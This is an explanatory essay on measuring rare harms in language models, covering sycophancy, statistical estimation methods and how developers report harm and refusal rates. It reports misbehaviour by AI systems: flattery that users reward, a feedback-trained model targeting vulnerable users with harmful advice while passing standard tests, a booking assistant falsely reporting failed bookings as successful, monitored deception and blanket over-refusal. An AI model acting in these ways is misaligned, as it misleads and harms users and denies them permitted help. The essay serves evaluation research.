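Users were also more likely to return to HH, so measuring loyalty instead of votes wouldn't have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if people tire of flattery after a few weeks, but not if they keep enjoying it, and daily visits don't show whether a user is satisfied or dependent.

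The complaints after the release came from the most vocal users, so they don't prove that most users had changed their minds. The A/B test covered a broader group, which may have continued to like the update. If so, the test correctly measured what people preferred, and the mistake was to treat their preference as evidence that the update was good for them.

The update is weaker evidence about rare harm. Flattery turned up in ordinary conversations, and users noticed it within a day or two. A small set of questions written to provoke flattery would probably have exposed it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A harm that affected one conversation in 10,000 would have been much harder to find and wouldn't have caused such a quick outcry.

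OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said were too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A head-to-head comparison with HH couldn't have shown that GG also flattered people too much.

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a fault is its testers' judgment. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes limit how far good results with users can override other evidence, as they did in April.

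User approval still influenced OpenAI. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer who judged GPT-5 by its popularity could have mistaken a safety improvement for a decline.

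*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) of The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI relied on pairwise votes well beyond the April update, training with side-by-side choices that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. According to a passage quoted by ziyunli, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals did well with people but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman still wanted to make "better use of user signals" in December 2025.

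### Do people prefer flattering answers?

The GPT-4o update changed many things at once, so it can't show how much flattery alone affects approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of flattery in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

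| Effect of the flattering chatbot | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

Participants rated the flattering answers more highly, even though those answers made them less willing to apologize or put things right. They called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did the other one, so they probably did not realize they were favoring flattery.

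Each participant rated only one chatbot, so the study has no win rate, but we can roughly estimate one for the real conflicts from the margins of error. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who had talked to the flattering chatbot would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. If we count the flattering answers as the harmful ones, q is about 0.41.

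In the live experiment, however, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, rather than to give balanced advice. Some participants may have rated it lower for being harsh or unfair, so flattery's advantage over tactful honesty could be smaller than the experiment suggests. The imagined disputes are a somewhat better test because their critical answers followed the community's own arguments.

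### When the harmed users approve

Conversations outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In the worst cases, Claude agreed that a user was the victim of a conspiracy, or wrote every message a user sent in a romance. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

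Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often to interactions with a moderate or severe problem than to interactions overall.

Users who had visibly come to harm gave more or fewer thumbs-ups than average depending on whether they recognized the harm. People who had sent a message written by Claude often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and as a group they gave far fewer. People who had adopted a false belief gave more. Users can vote against a harm they recognize, but someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory thinks the chatbot was helpful.

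This is some of the most direct evidence on how users rate an uncommon harm, but each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings also combine moderate and severe problems, so they don't show how people rate the rarest cases alone.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer and used to score answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out the problem, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the answers the preference model scored highest. These contained about as many problem answers as a random selection. Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, yet on these prompts it performed much like a judge with a q of one half.

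When an update puts only a few users at risk, their votes would hardly change the win rate even if they did object. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. If an update harmed only these users, and all of them voted against it while other users split evenly, the developer would need about 16 million votes to detect the change.

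A model can also learn to single out the users who will reward it for harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one set of conversations, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most rated sound advice highly, but 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

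The model learned to distinguish the two groups by details in their background. It encouraged the vulnerable 2% and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model because the tests lacked the cues that triggered the behavior.

Suppose the trained model were compared with the original and were equally good, except that it gave harmful advice to all of the vulnerable users. If every vulnerable user voted for the harmful advice, the trained model would win 51% of the comparisons and lead by about seven Elo points. If experts judged the same conversations and always rejected the harmful advice, it would win 49% and trail by about seven points, even though the harm would be identical.

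Williams and colleagues used simulated users whose ratings came from another language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. The 2% share of vulnerable users was also an assumption. But the model could find these users even when they weren't labeled as gullible, and larger models from another family also learned harmful behavior from this kind of feedback.

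Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in one case it produced a subtler version. A booking assistant had learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it talked users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. The researchers recommend reading suspicious answers from the training conversations, because a test with different users may never trigger the behavior.

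## Estimating how often a model produces rare harm

Voters can overlook or even reward harm, so a developer who wants to know how often a model produces it has to measure that rate directly. The simplest way is to collect answers and count the harmful ones. A count of zero is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may be safe or the test may have been too small to catch any harm.

### What a clean test rules out

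Suppose a model's harm rate is p and the developer checks n independent answers. The chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After n clean answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/n.

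After 3,000 clean answers, the bound is about 0.1%, which is the old version's harm rate in the running example. A model with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. With only 1,000 answers, even the new version, which produces harm twice as often, would pass about one time in seven.

If the test finds one harmful answer, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, to about 6.3/n. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every harmful answer. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound for a test that finds none doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

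A bound of 0.1% is weak for a popular product. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so a harm that occurs once in a million answers would happen about 2,500 times a day. Ruling out a higher rate by counting would require grading three million answers and finding no cases of the harm.

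### Unusual prompts and unusual answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to its probability. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another time. If r(c) is the probability that the answer to prompt c is harmful, the harm rate is the average of r(c) over all prompts.

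A harm rate of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful answer, or that every prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting one. A test that collects one answer to each of 1,000 prompts finds no harmful answers 37% of the time in both cases. If the test instead collects 100 answers to each of 10 prompts, it finds none 99% of the time in the first case and 37% of the time in the second. Repeating a prompt reveals unusual answers to that prompt but gives no information about prompts outside the test.

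Safety teams have mostly looked for prompts that make a model fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding such a prompt doesn't show how often the model fails.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harm a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and then 10,000 random answers. An automated grader scored every answer for how much it would help a malicious user.

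| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are equally safe when judged by their greedy answers. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request. A developer who collects only a few answers per prompt could therefore pick the wrong model.

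With so many tries, even a very accurate grader can greatly overstate how many requests draw a harmful answer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would seem to have drawn a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader was more accurate than that. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, it raised at most about one per 50,000 answers. It may make more mistakes on other models' answers, though.

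The last column also does not distinguish a request that draws harm once in 10,000 tries from one that draws it half the time. To tell them apart, the developer needs r(c) itself. Estimating a probability of 0.1% to within about 10% takes about 100,000 ordinary answers to a single prompt.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a statistical technique that makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator prepares a variant of the model that gives harmful answers more often, samples answers from this variant, and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With k sampled answers x1, …, xk, the estimate is

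r̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xi) · P(xi)/S(xi),

where P(xi) is the answer's probability under the original model, S(xi) is its probability under the sampling model, and h(xi) is 1 if the grader calls the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, two of them harmful, and the original model's true rate of harm is 0.1%. The table compares a good sampling model with a bad one.

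| Answer | Original model | Good sampling model | Weight | Bad sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 49.9% | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Safe answer | 99.9% | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |

If 52 of 100 answers from the good sampling model are harmful, the estimate is 52 × 0.002/100, or 0.104%. This is very close to the true rate and about as precise as an estimate from 100,000 ordinary answers.

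The bad sampling model gives just as many harmful answers, but very few of them are B. About 90% of the time, a batch of 100 contains no B, and the estimate comes out near 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. When a single B appears, the estimate jumps to about 0.8%. The errors balance out over many batches, but a developer who runs one batch will probably see a steady estimate that is far too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a batch can look stable because the batch has missed a route to harm that the original model often takes.

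Angell and colleagues compared their importance-sampling estimates with plain counts from 10,000 answers. They found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it helped most where the behavior was rarest.

The comparison with plain counts doesn't cover the rarest harms, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that had produced no harm in 10,000 ordinary answers. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible count could confirm.

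If the saving carried over to the running example, the developer would need roughly 1,200 to 2,400 answers from each version instead of 23,500. But the saving applies to unusual answers to a given prompt and doesn't reduce the number of different prompts the test needs, so it helps less when a few unusual prompts cause most of the harm.

### What the estimate depends on

To make the sampling model, Angell and colleagues needed the original model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A developer has the weights for its own models, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot doesn't.

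The estimate also depends heavily on the grader. A harm that the grader doesn't recognize counts as zero, however many samples the evaluator collects. False alarms can distort the estimate even more. In the example, a safe answer has a weight of about 2, which is a thousand times the weight of a harmful answer from the good sampling model. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in a batch of 100, the estimate jumps from 0.1% to about 2.1%. An evaluator should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights.

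Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, re-ran importance sampling on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples. The average estimates were off by 31% on a prompt about disinformation, 44% on one about harassment and 129% on one about illegal goods. Their own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, in the same order.

This is weak evidence for either method. Harmful answers were fairly common on these prompts, at 0.25% to 3.8%, and plain counting with the same budget in each of the five runs should typically have been off by only about 9%, 7% and 28% on the three prompts. On two of the prompts, the sampling model, which was supposed to be more prone to harm, gave harmful answers less often than the original model, so the re-run may not have reproduced the method well.

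The rival method has a more convincing advantage when the definition of harm changes. It samples only from the original model, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished answers that seem likely to turn out harmful, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on a tiny story-writing model, then widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the same samples. The error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58% because its sampling model had concentrated on the original kind of harm. The error of one version of the rival method stayed within 4%. Safety teams often revise their definitions, so being able to reuse samples could save them from repeating a test.

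For much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, Yang and colleagues report that their form of importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, even after accounting for training the sampling model. Most of these tests used small models and events chosen so that the researchers could check the estimates, such as the appearance of certain tokens. Even then, with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the middle 95% or so of runs included errors of up to about a factor of 16. Estimates this accurate can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but they can't show that the rate of a harm has doubled. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

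### From test prompts to a deployment

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold even for a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. In a sample of the requests, each answered 100 times, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. Picking the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of rewording, but an attacker can also try many versions and use the worst.

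To predict what will happen after release, a developer therefore has to consider the whole range of prompts. If a share s of prompts carries a risk above some threshold, the chance that n new prompts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

Angell and colleagues estimated s from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst risks among the rest quite well. The test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could land on both sides. This approach also can't predict a risk higher than any in the test set.

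Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict those higher risks using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns.

Their method starts by estimating r for each test prompt and converting it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r), which is higher for riskier prompts. Among the riskiest prompts, the score and the share of prompts that score at least as high should follow a straight line:

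ln(share) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the highest risk among n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose we estimate from a test of 1,000 prompts that the riskiest prompt in 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. From the first estimate to the second, −ln r falls by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln r falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which gives the following forecasts.

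| Number of prompts | Risk of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The same line forecasts how many prompts will exceed a chosen level of risk. It also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once, which is 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)…(1 − rn). That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky: it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each carry a risk of one in 100,000.

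### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for much larger sets, and compared the forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

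| Forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of any harmful answer | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |

A few very bad forecasts seem to account for much of the error in the first row, since 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. Larger tests also helped.

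*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure, while one that is too high causes false alarms and wastes auditors' time. The extreme value method tended to overestimate the risk of the worst prompt, underestimating it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence, although a model can give away the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5. Forecasts of whether any prompt would draw the keyword more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. But this test extended only to 10,000 prompts, and an answer can contain a keyword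 without being useful to an attacker.

The method draws its line from only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can tilt the line badly, and a small test set may contain none of the truly dangerous prompts. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test, but attackers change tactics and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues checked its forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, while a popular chatbot may receive a million times as many.

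The forecasts are typically off by a factor of 20, so a developer comparing two versions could not use them to detect a doubling of harm. They are more useful for judging whether a harm that never appeared in testing is likely to appear in the first week after release.

### Describing the worst outcomes

A harm rate counts every harmful answer equally. If graders also score severity, the developer can describe the tail, meaning the few worst answers. Suppose the old version of a model gives 20 answers, which graders score from 0 (harmless) to 100 (lethal). Fifteen answers score 0 and the others score 5, 10, 20, 40 and 40. The new version gets the same scores, except that one of the 40s becomes 100.

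| Summary | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.75 | 8.75 |
| Share scoring 20 or more | 15% | 15% |
| Worst of 5, on average | 22.6 | 37.6 |
| 90% quantile | 20 | 20 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 40 | 70 |

**Worst of k** is the most severe score among k answers. The table gives its average over every set of 5 from the 20 answers. The lethal answer appears in a quarter of those sets, so raising its score by 60 points raises the average by 15. Researchers usually draw the k answers from the same prompt to see how badly a model can do if someone keeps asking.

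How the result changes with k also shows whether failures are concentrated on particular prompts or occur by chance on any prompt. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models, applies worst of k to competition mathematics by measuring the chance that all k answers to a problem are correct. One model's score fell from 70.4% for one answer to 44.4% for 16. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, the score would have fallen to about 0.4%. The model must therefore have solved many problems almost every time and failed mostly on the others.

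*CARM* warns that worst of k doesn't measure how a model handles unfamiliar or hostile prompts. One could instead take the worst result over k rewordings of a prompt, as *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) does. There, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked about equally reliable with a few rewordings, but GPT-4.1-mini looked more reliable as the number grew. Both measures depend on k, so two scores are comparable only if k is the same. A single grading error can also decide the result, since only the worst score counts.

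**A quantile** is the score that a given share of answers don't exceed. In the example, 18 of the 20 answers score 20 or less, so the 90% quantile is 20. It doesn't change when an answer becomes lethal, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst 10% are.

Quantiles can still catch problems that an average hides. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) tested 20 system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. They required the toxicity score at the 92.5% quantile to stay below 0.05, with 95% confidence. The prompt that produced the most helpful answers on average broke this limit, and its answer at that quantile explained how to sabotage a roller coaster. They chose the most helpful prompt among those that passed, and with it the chatbot refused the same request. But a limit at the 92.5% quantile does not restrict the worst 7.5%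 of answers, and the harms in the running example make up a far smaller share than that.

Such bounds hold only for prompts like those in the test. Zollo and colleagues calculated a bound on median toxicity from ordinary prompts, but the true median for deliberately hostile prompts was slightly above it. A bound that allowed for the change in prompts held, but it was nearly 20 times the true median.

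**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, comes from finance and is the mean of the worst share of outcomes. If Q(u) is the u-quantile, the CVaR of the worst 1 − β is

CVaR = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from β to 1.

The worst 10% of the 20 answers are the worst two, so CVaR rises from (40 + 40)/2 = 40 to (40 + 100)/2 = 70.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer CVaR because quantiles often understate the danger in the tail. They use it to decide which answers a chatbot may show. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt in a sample, and both people and an automated scorer rate the answers for harm. They then choose the most lenient cut-off on the automated score that keeps the CVaR of the human ratings within a set limit, with a margin for sampling error. After release, the chatbot shows only answers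 that score below the cut-off and declines if there are none.

With a large enough sample, the limit holds even if the automated scorer's ratings often differ from people's. A poor scorer mainly makes the system more restrictive. The guarantee again depends on future prompts resembling the sample.

CVaR is a mean, so a lethal answer scored 100 and a moderate one scored 40 count the same as two serious ones scored 70 each. It also requires numerical severity scores, which people may dispute, and a choice of how much of the tail to include. To see how much that choice matters in the running example, suppose every harmful answer scores 100 and every other answer scores 0.

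| Summary | Old version, 0.1% harmful | New version, 0.2% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 10, on average | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% quantile | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 100 | 100 |

The 99% quantile doesn't detect the regression, while the 99.9% quantile moves from one end of the scale to the other. CVaR doubles if it covers the worst 1% of answers but doesn't change if it covers only the worst 0.1%, all of which were already lethal in the old version. A developer should therefore choose the share before the test and report the harm rate as well.

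None of these summaries makes rare harm easier to find. Here, the CVaR of the worst 1% is the harm rate on a different scale, so the developer needs as many answers to detect a doubling with CVaR as with a count of harmful answers.

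## Ways to report safety beside helpfulness

A developer who has counted harmful answers still has to decide how to report them beside gains in helpfulness. In the opening example, the new version won 52% of 10,000 comparisons and gave dangerous advice 20 times, compared with 10 for the old version. Suppose all of this advice came in answer to 50 requests about combining medicines, false refusals didn't change, and voters and graders recognize every dangerous answer. The table reports these results in six ways.

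| Format | What it shows in the example | What it costs to detect the doubling | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall win rate | 52%, so the new version looks better | 7.8 million comparisons, with no other difference between the versions | Write longer, friendlier or more flattering answers |
| Separate win rates | Helpfulness about 52%; safety 49.95%, from 10 wins, 20 losses and 9,970 ties | A second question per pair, on about 23,500 pairs | Apologize more and sound cautious |
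| Harm rate with an upper bound, plus false-refusal rate | Harm rises from 0.10% (at most 0.17%) to 0.20% (at most 0.29%); false refusals stay level | About 23,500 graded answers per version, plus a set of harmless prompts | Pick easy prompts or define harm narrowly |
| Severity-weighted harm | Doubles if the mix of mild and severe harm stays the same | The same answers, plus a severity grade for each harmful one | Choose the weights after seeing the results |
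| Results by category | Harm on medicine questions rises from 20% to 40% | About 80 answers per version in that category, and as many in every other | Merge a bad category with a good one |
| Release rule with a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 percentage points | The new version fails, because harm may have risen by as much as 0.19 points | About 49,400 graded answers per version | Set a generous margin, or use it up at every release |

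The upper bounds on the harm rates hold with 95% confidence.

### Asking separately which answer is safer

A developer who holds a separate safety vote can still obscure the result by reporting it as a win rate. A score of 49.95% looks like a draw, but the new version lost 20 of the 30 requests on which the two versions differed in safety. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately takes no extra effort and makes the problem much easier to see.

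AI companies publish most of their safety results in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI recruited 25 experts with backgrounds in defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security to try to get help planning violent attacks. Each message went to two unnamed models at once, gpt-5-thinking and the older o3, and the experts rated which answer was safer. They rated gpt-5-thinking's answer safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%.

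An interval that narrow implies about 4,500 independent ratings, or 180 per expert. If the experts always recognized harm and based their votes on it alone, gpt-5-thinking's harm rate in these conversations would have been 30 percentage points lower than o3's. But OpenAI attributes the result partly to how much detail the answers gave, so in many votes the experts may have been comparing two harmful answers or two harmless ones. The win rate doesn't show how often either model gave an attacker something useful.

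OpenAI also calls the effect large, citing a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, in this case 65.1% and 34.9%, the two models' shares of the same votes. Compared with an even split, h is about 0.31, which by the usual convention is closer to a small effect than a medium one.

A win on one kind of harm may not extend to others. Microsoft's testers, who ran almost a million hostile conversations covering 18 kinds of harm, also judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 on dangerous capabilities and forbidden content. But they found that it still had room to improve in some situations where a user seemed to be in mental or emotional distress.

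### Publishing harm rates

OpenAI usually publishes the share of answers that were not unsafe, which makes large changes in the harm rate look small. On jailbreaks that asked for violent content, o3 scored 0.992 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.999. The harm rates were 0.8% and 0.1%, an eightfold drop.

Small regressions are hard to notice for the same reason. On the same jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored 0.955 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.948. OpenAI describes the two models as close to parity, but the harm rate rose from 4.5% to 5.2%. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 15,000 answers from each model, so readers need to know the number of prompts as well as the scores.

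The choice of prompts also determines which changes a test can find. OpenAI said its older standard set had become too easy to give a useful signal of incremental changes. It built the replacement around requests its existing models handled badly, which makes the new set good at showing progress but less good at finding regressions. The set contains few requests of the kinds older models handled well, so it can miss a new version's failures on them.

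A developer can also measure harm in real use. In April, the A/B test that favored the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not reveal the problem because it measured whether users liked the new version. For GPT-5, OpenAI could detect sycophancy in early A/B tests because it measured how many answers in a random sample were sycophantic. Sycophancy was 69% lower than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

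OpenAI did something similar for deception, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hadn't done. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use, and flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In an internal test, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If it was equally accurate here, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the true rate for gpt-5-thinking was about

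2.1% × 0.81/0.84 ≈ 2.0%.

Publishing a grader's error rates lets readers make this correction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated graders of single answers often do little better than chance when judging answers to jailbreaks.

### Publishing false refusals

A model can easily achieve a low harm rate by refusing more, so the harm rate should appear beside the false-refusal rate. The number of requests a safeguard blocks isn't a good substitute, because it counts harmful and harmless requests together. Anthropic's Claude Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos, which is offered to vetted users, but adds filters for cybersecurity and biology. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

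*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the change is a clear gain for users, but the number of blocks would also fall if more harmful requests got through. To tell these cases apart, readers need the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests blocked, each measured on a known set.

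When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it instead. A user may hardly notice the difference on a simple question, so counting every block as a refusal would overstate how much helpfulness is lost.

Refusal rates can also rank models in the wrong order. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design and related research. The requests came in sets of three that described the same task with different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

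Someone who equates refusing with safety would put the model at 94.6% first. Since each level of risk had the same number of requests, that model must have refused at least 83.8% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused everything else. To measure how well models tell the levels apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which for refusals is

J = refusal rate on risky requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

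A model gets a J of 0 if it refuses all requests or none. For the model that refused 94.6% of requests, the highest possible J between the riskiest and safest levels was 0.16. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more requests than earlier versions but was no better at detecting the riskiest ones, and its J was 65% lower. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate could have mistaken the extra refusals for added safety.

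J isn't a direct measure of safety, because a refusal isn't always the right response to a risky subject. One of the riskiest requests was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, but such a protein might be useful as an antidote. Simple refusal rates also miss partial help. At the highest level of risk, nine of 18 leading models expressed reservations and then helped anyway.

### Weighting harm by severity

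Earlier OpenAI models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether a request seemed acceptable. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions, which rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. A model trained this way might give partial help, such as explaining how a dangerous virus spreads but leaving out laboratory instructions. OpenAI reports that the new method made answers safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. A count of harmful answers would have missed the drop in severity.

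Severity weights could capture it, but the choice of weights can decide which version looks safer. Suppose the old version's 10 harmful answers consist of 8 that could cause a stomach ache and 2 that could kill, while the new version's 20 consist of 19 and 1. If a stomach ache has a weight of 1 and a death has a weight of w, the totals are

old: 8 + 2w, and new: 19 + w.

The totals are equal when w is 11. With any higher weight, the new version looks safer, even though it gives twice as many harmful answers. Most people would weight a death far above 11, but then the comparison depends almost entirely on the old version giving two lethal answers and the new version giving one, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer should publish the counts at each severity level beside the weighted total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

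Severity ratings can also be used to excuse a regression. GPT-5's system card reports that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on requests for content about sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged that they broke the rules but were of low severity, and OpenAI promised improvements. That judgment is useful, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the severity scale and had people rate both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

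Safety reports can also summarize harm with grades. The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests models on 12 kinds of hazard and gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. In the first full version, a model was graded Good if it broke the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as a reference system. A buyer can understand such a grade at a glance, but a model's harm rate could almost triple without changing its grade.

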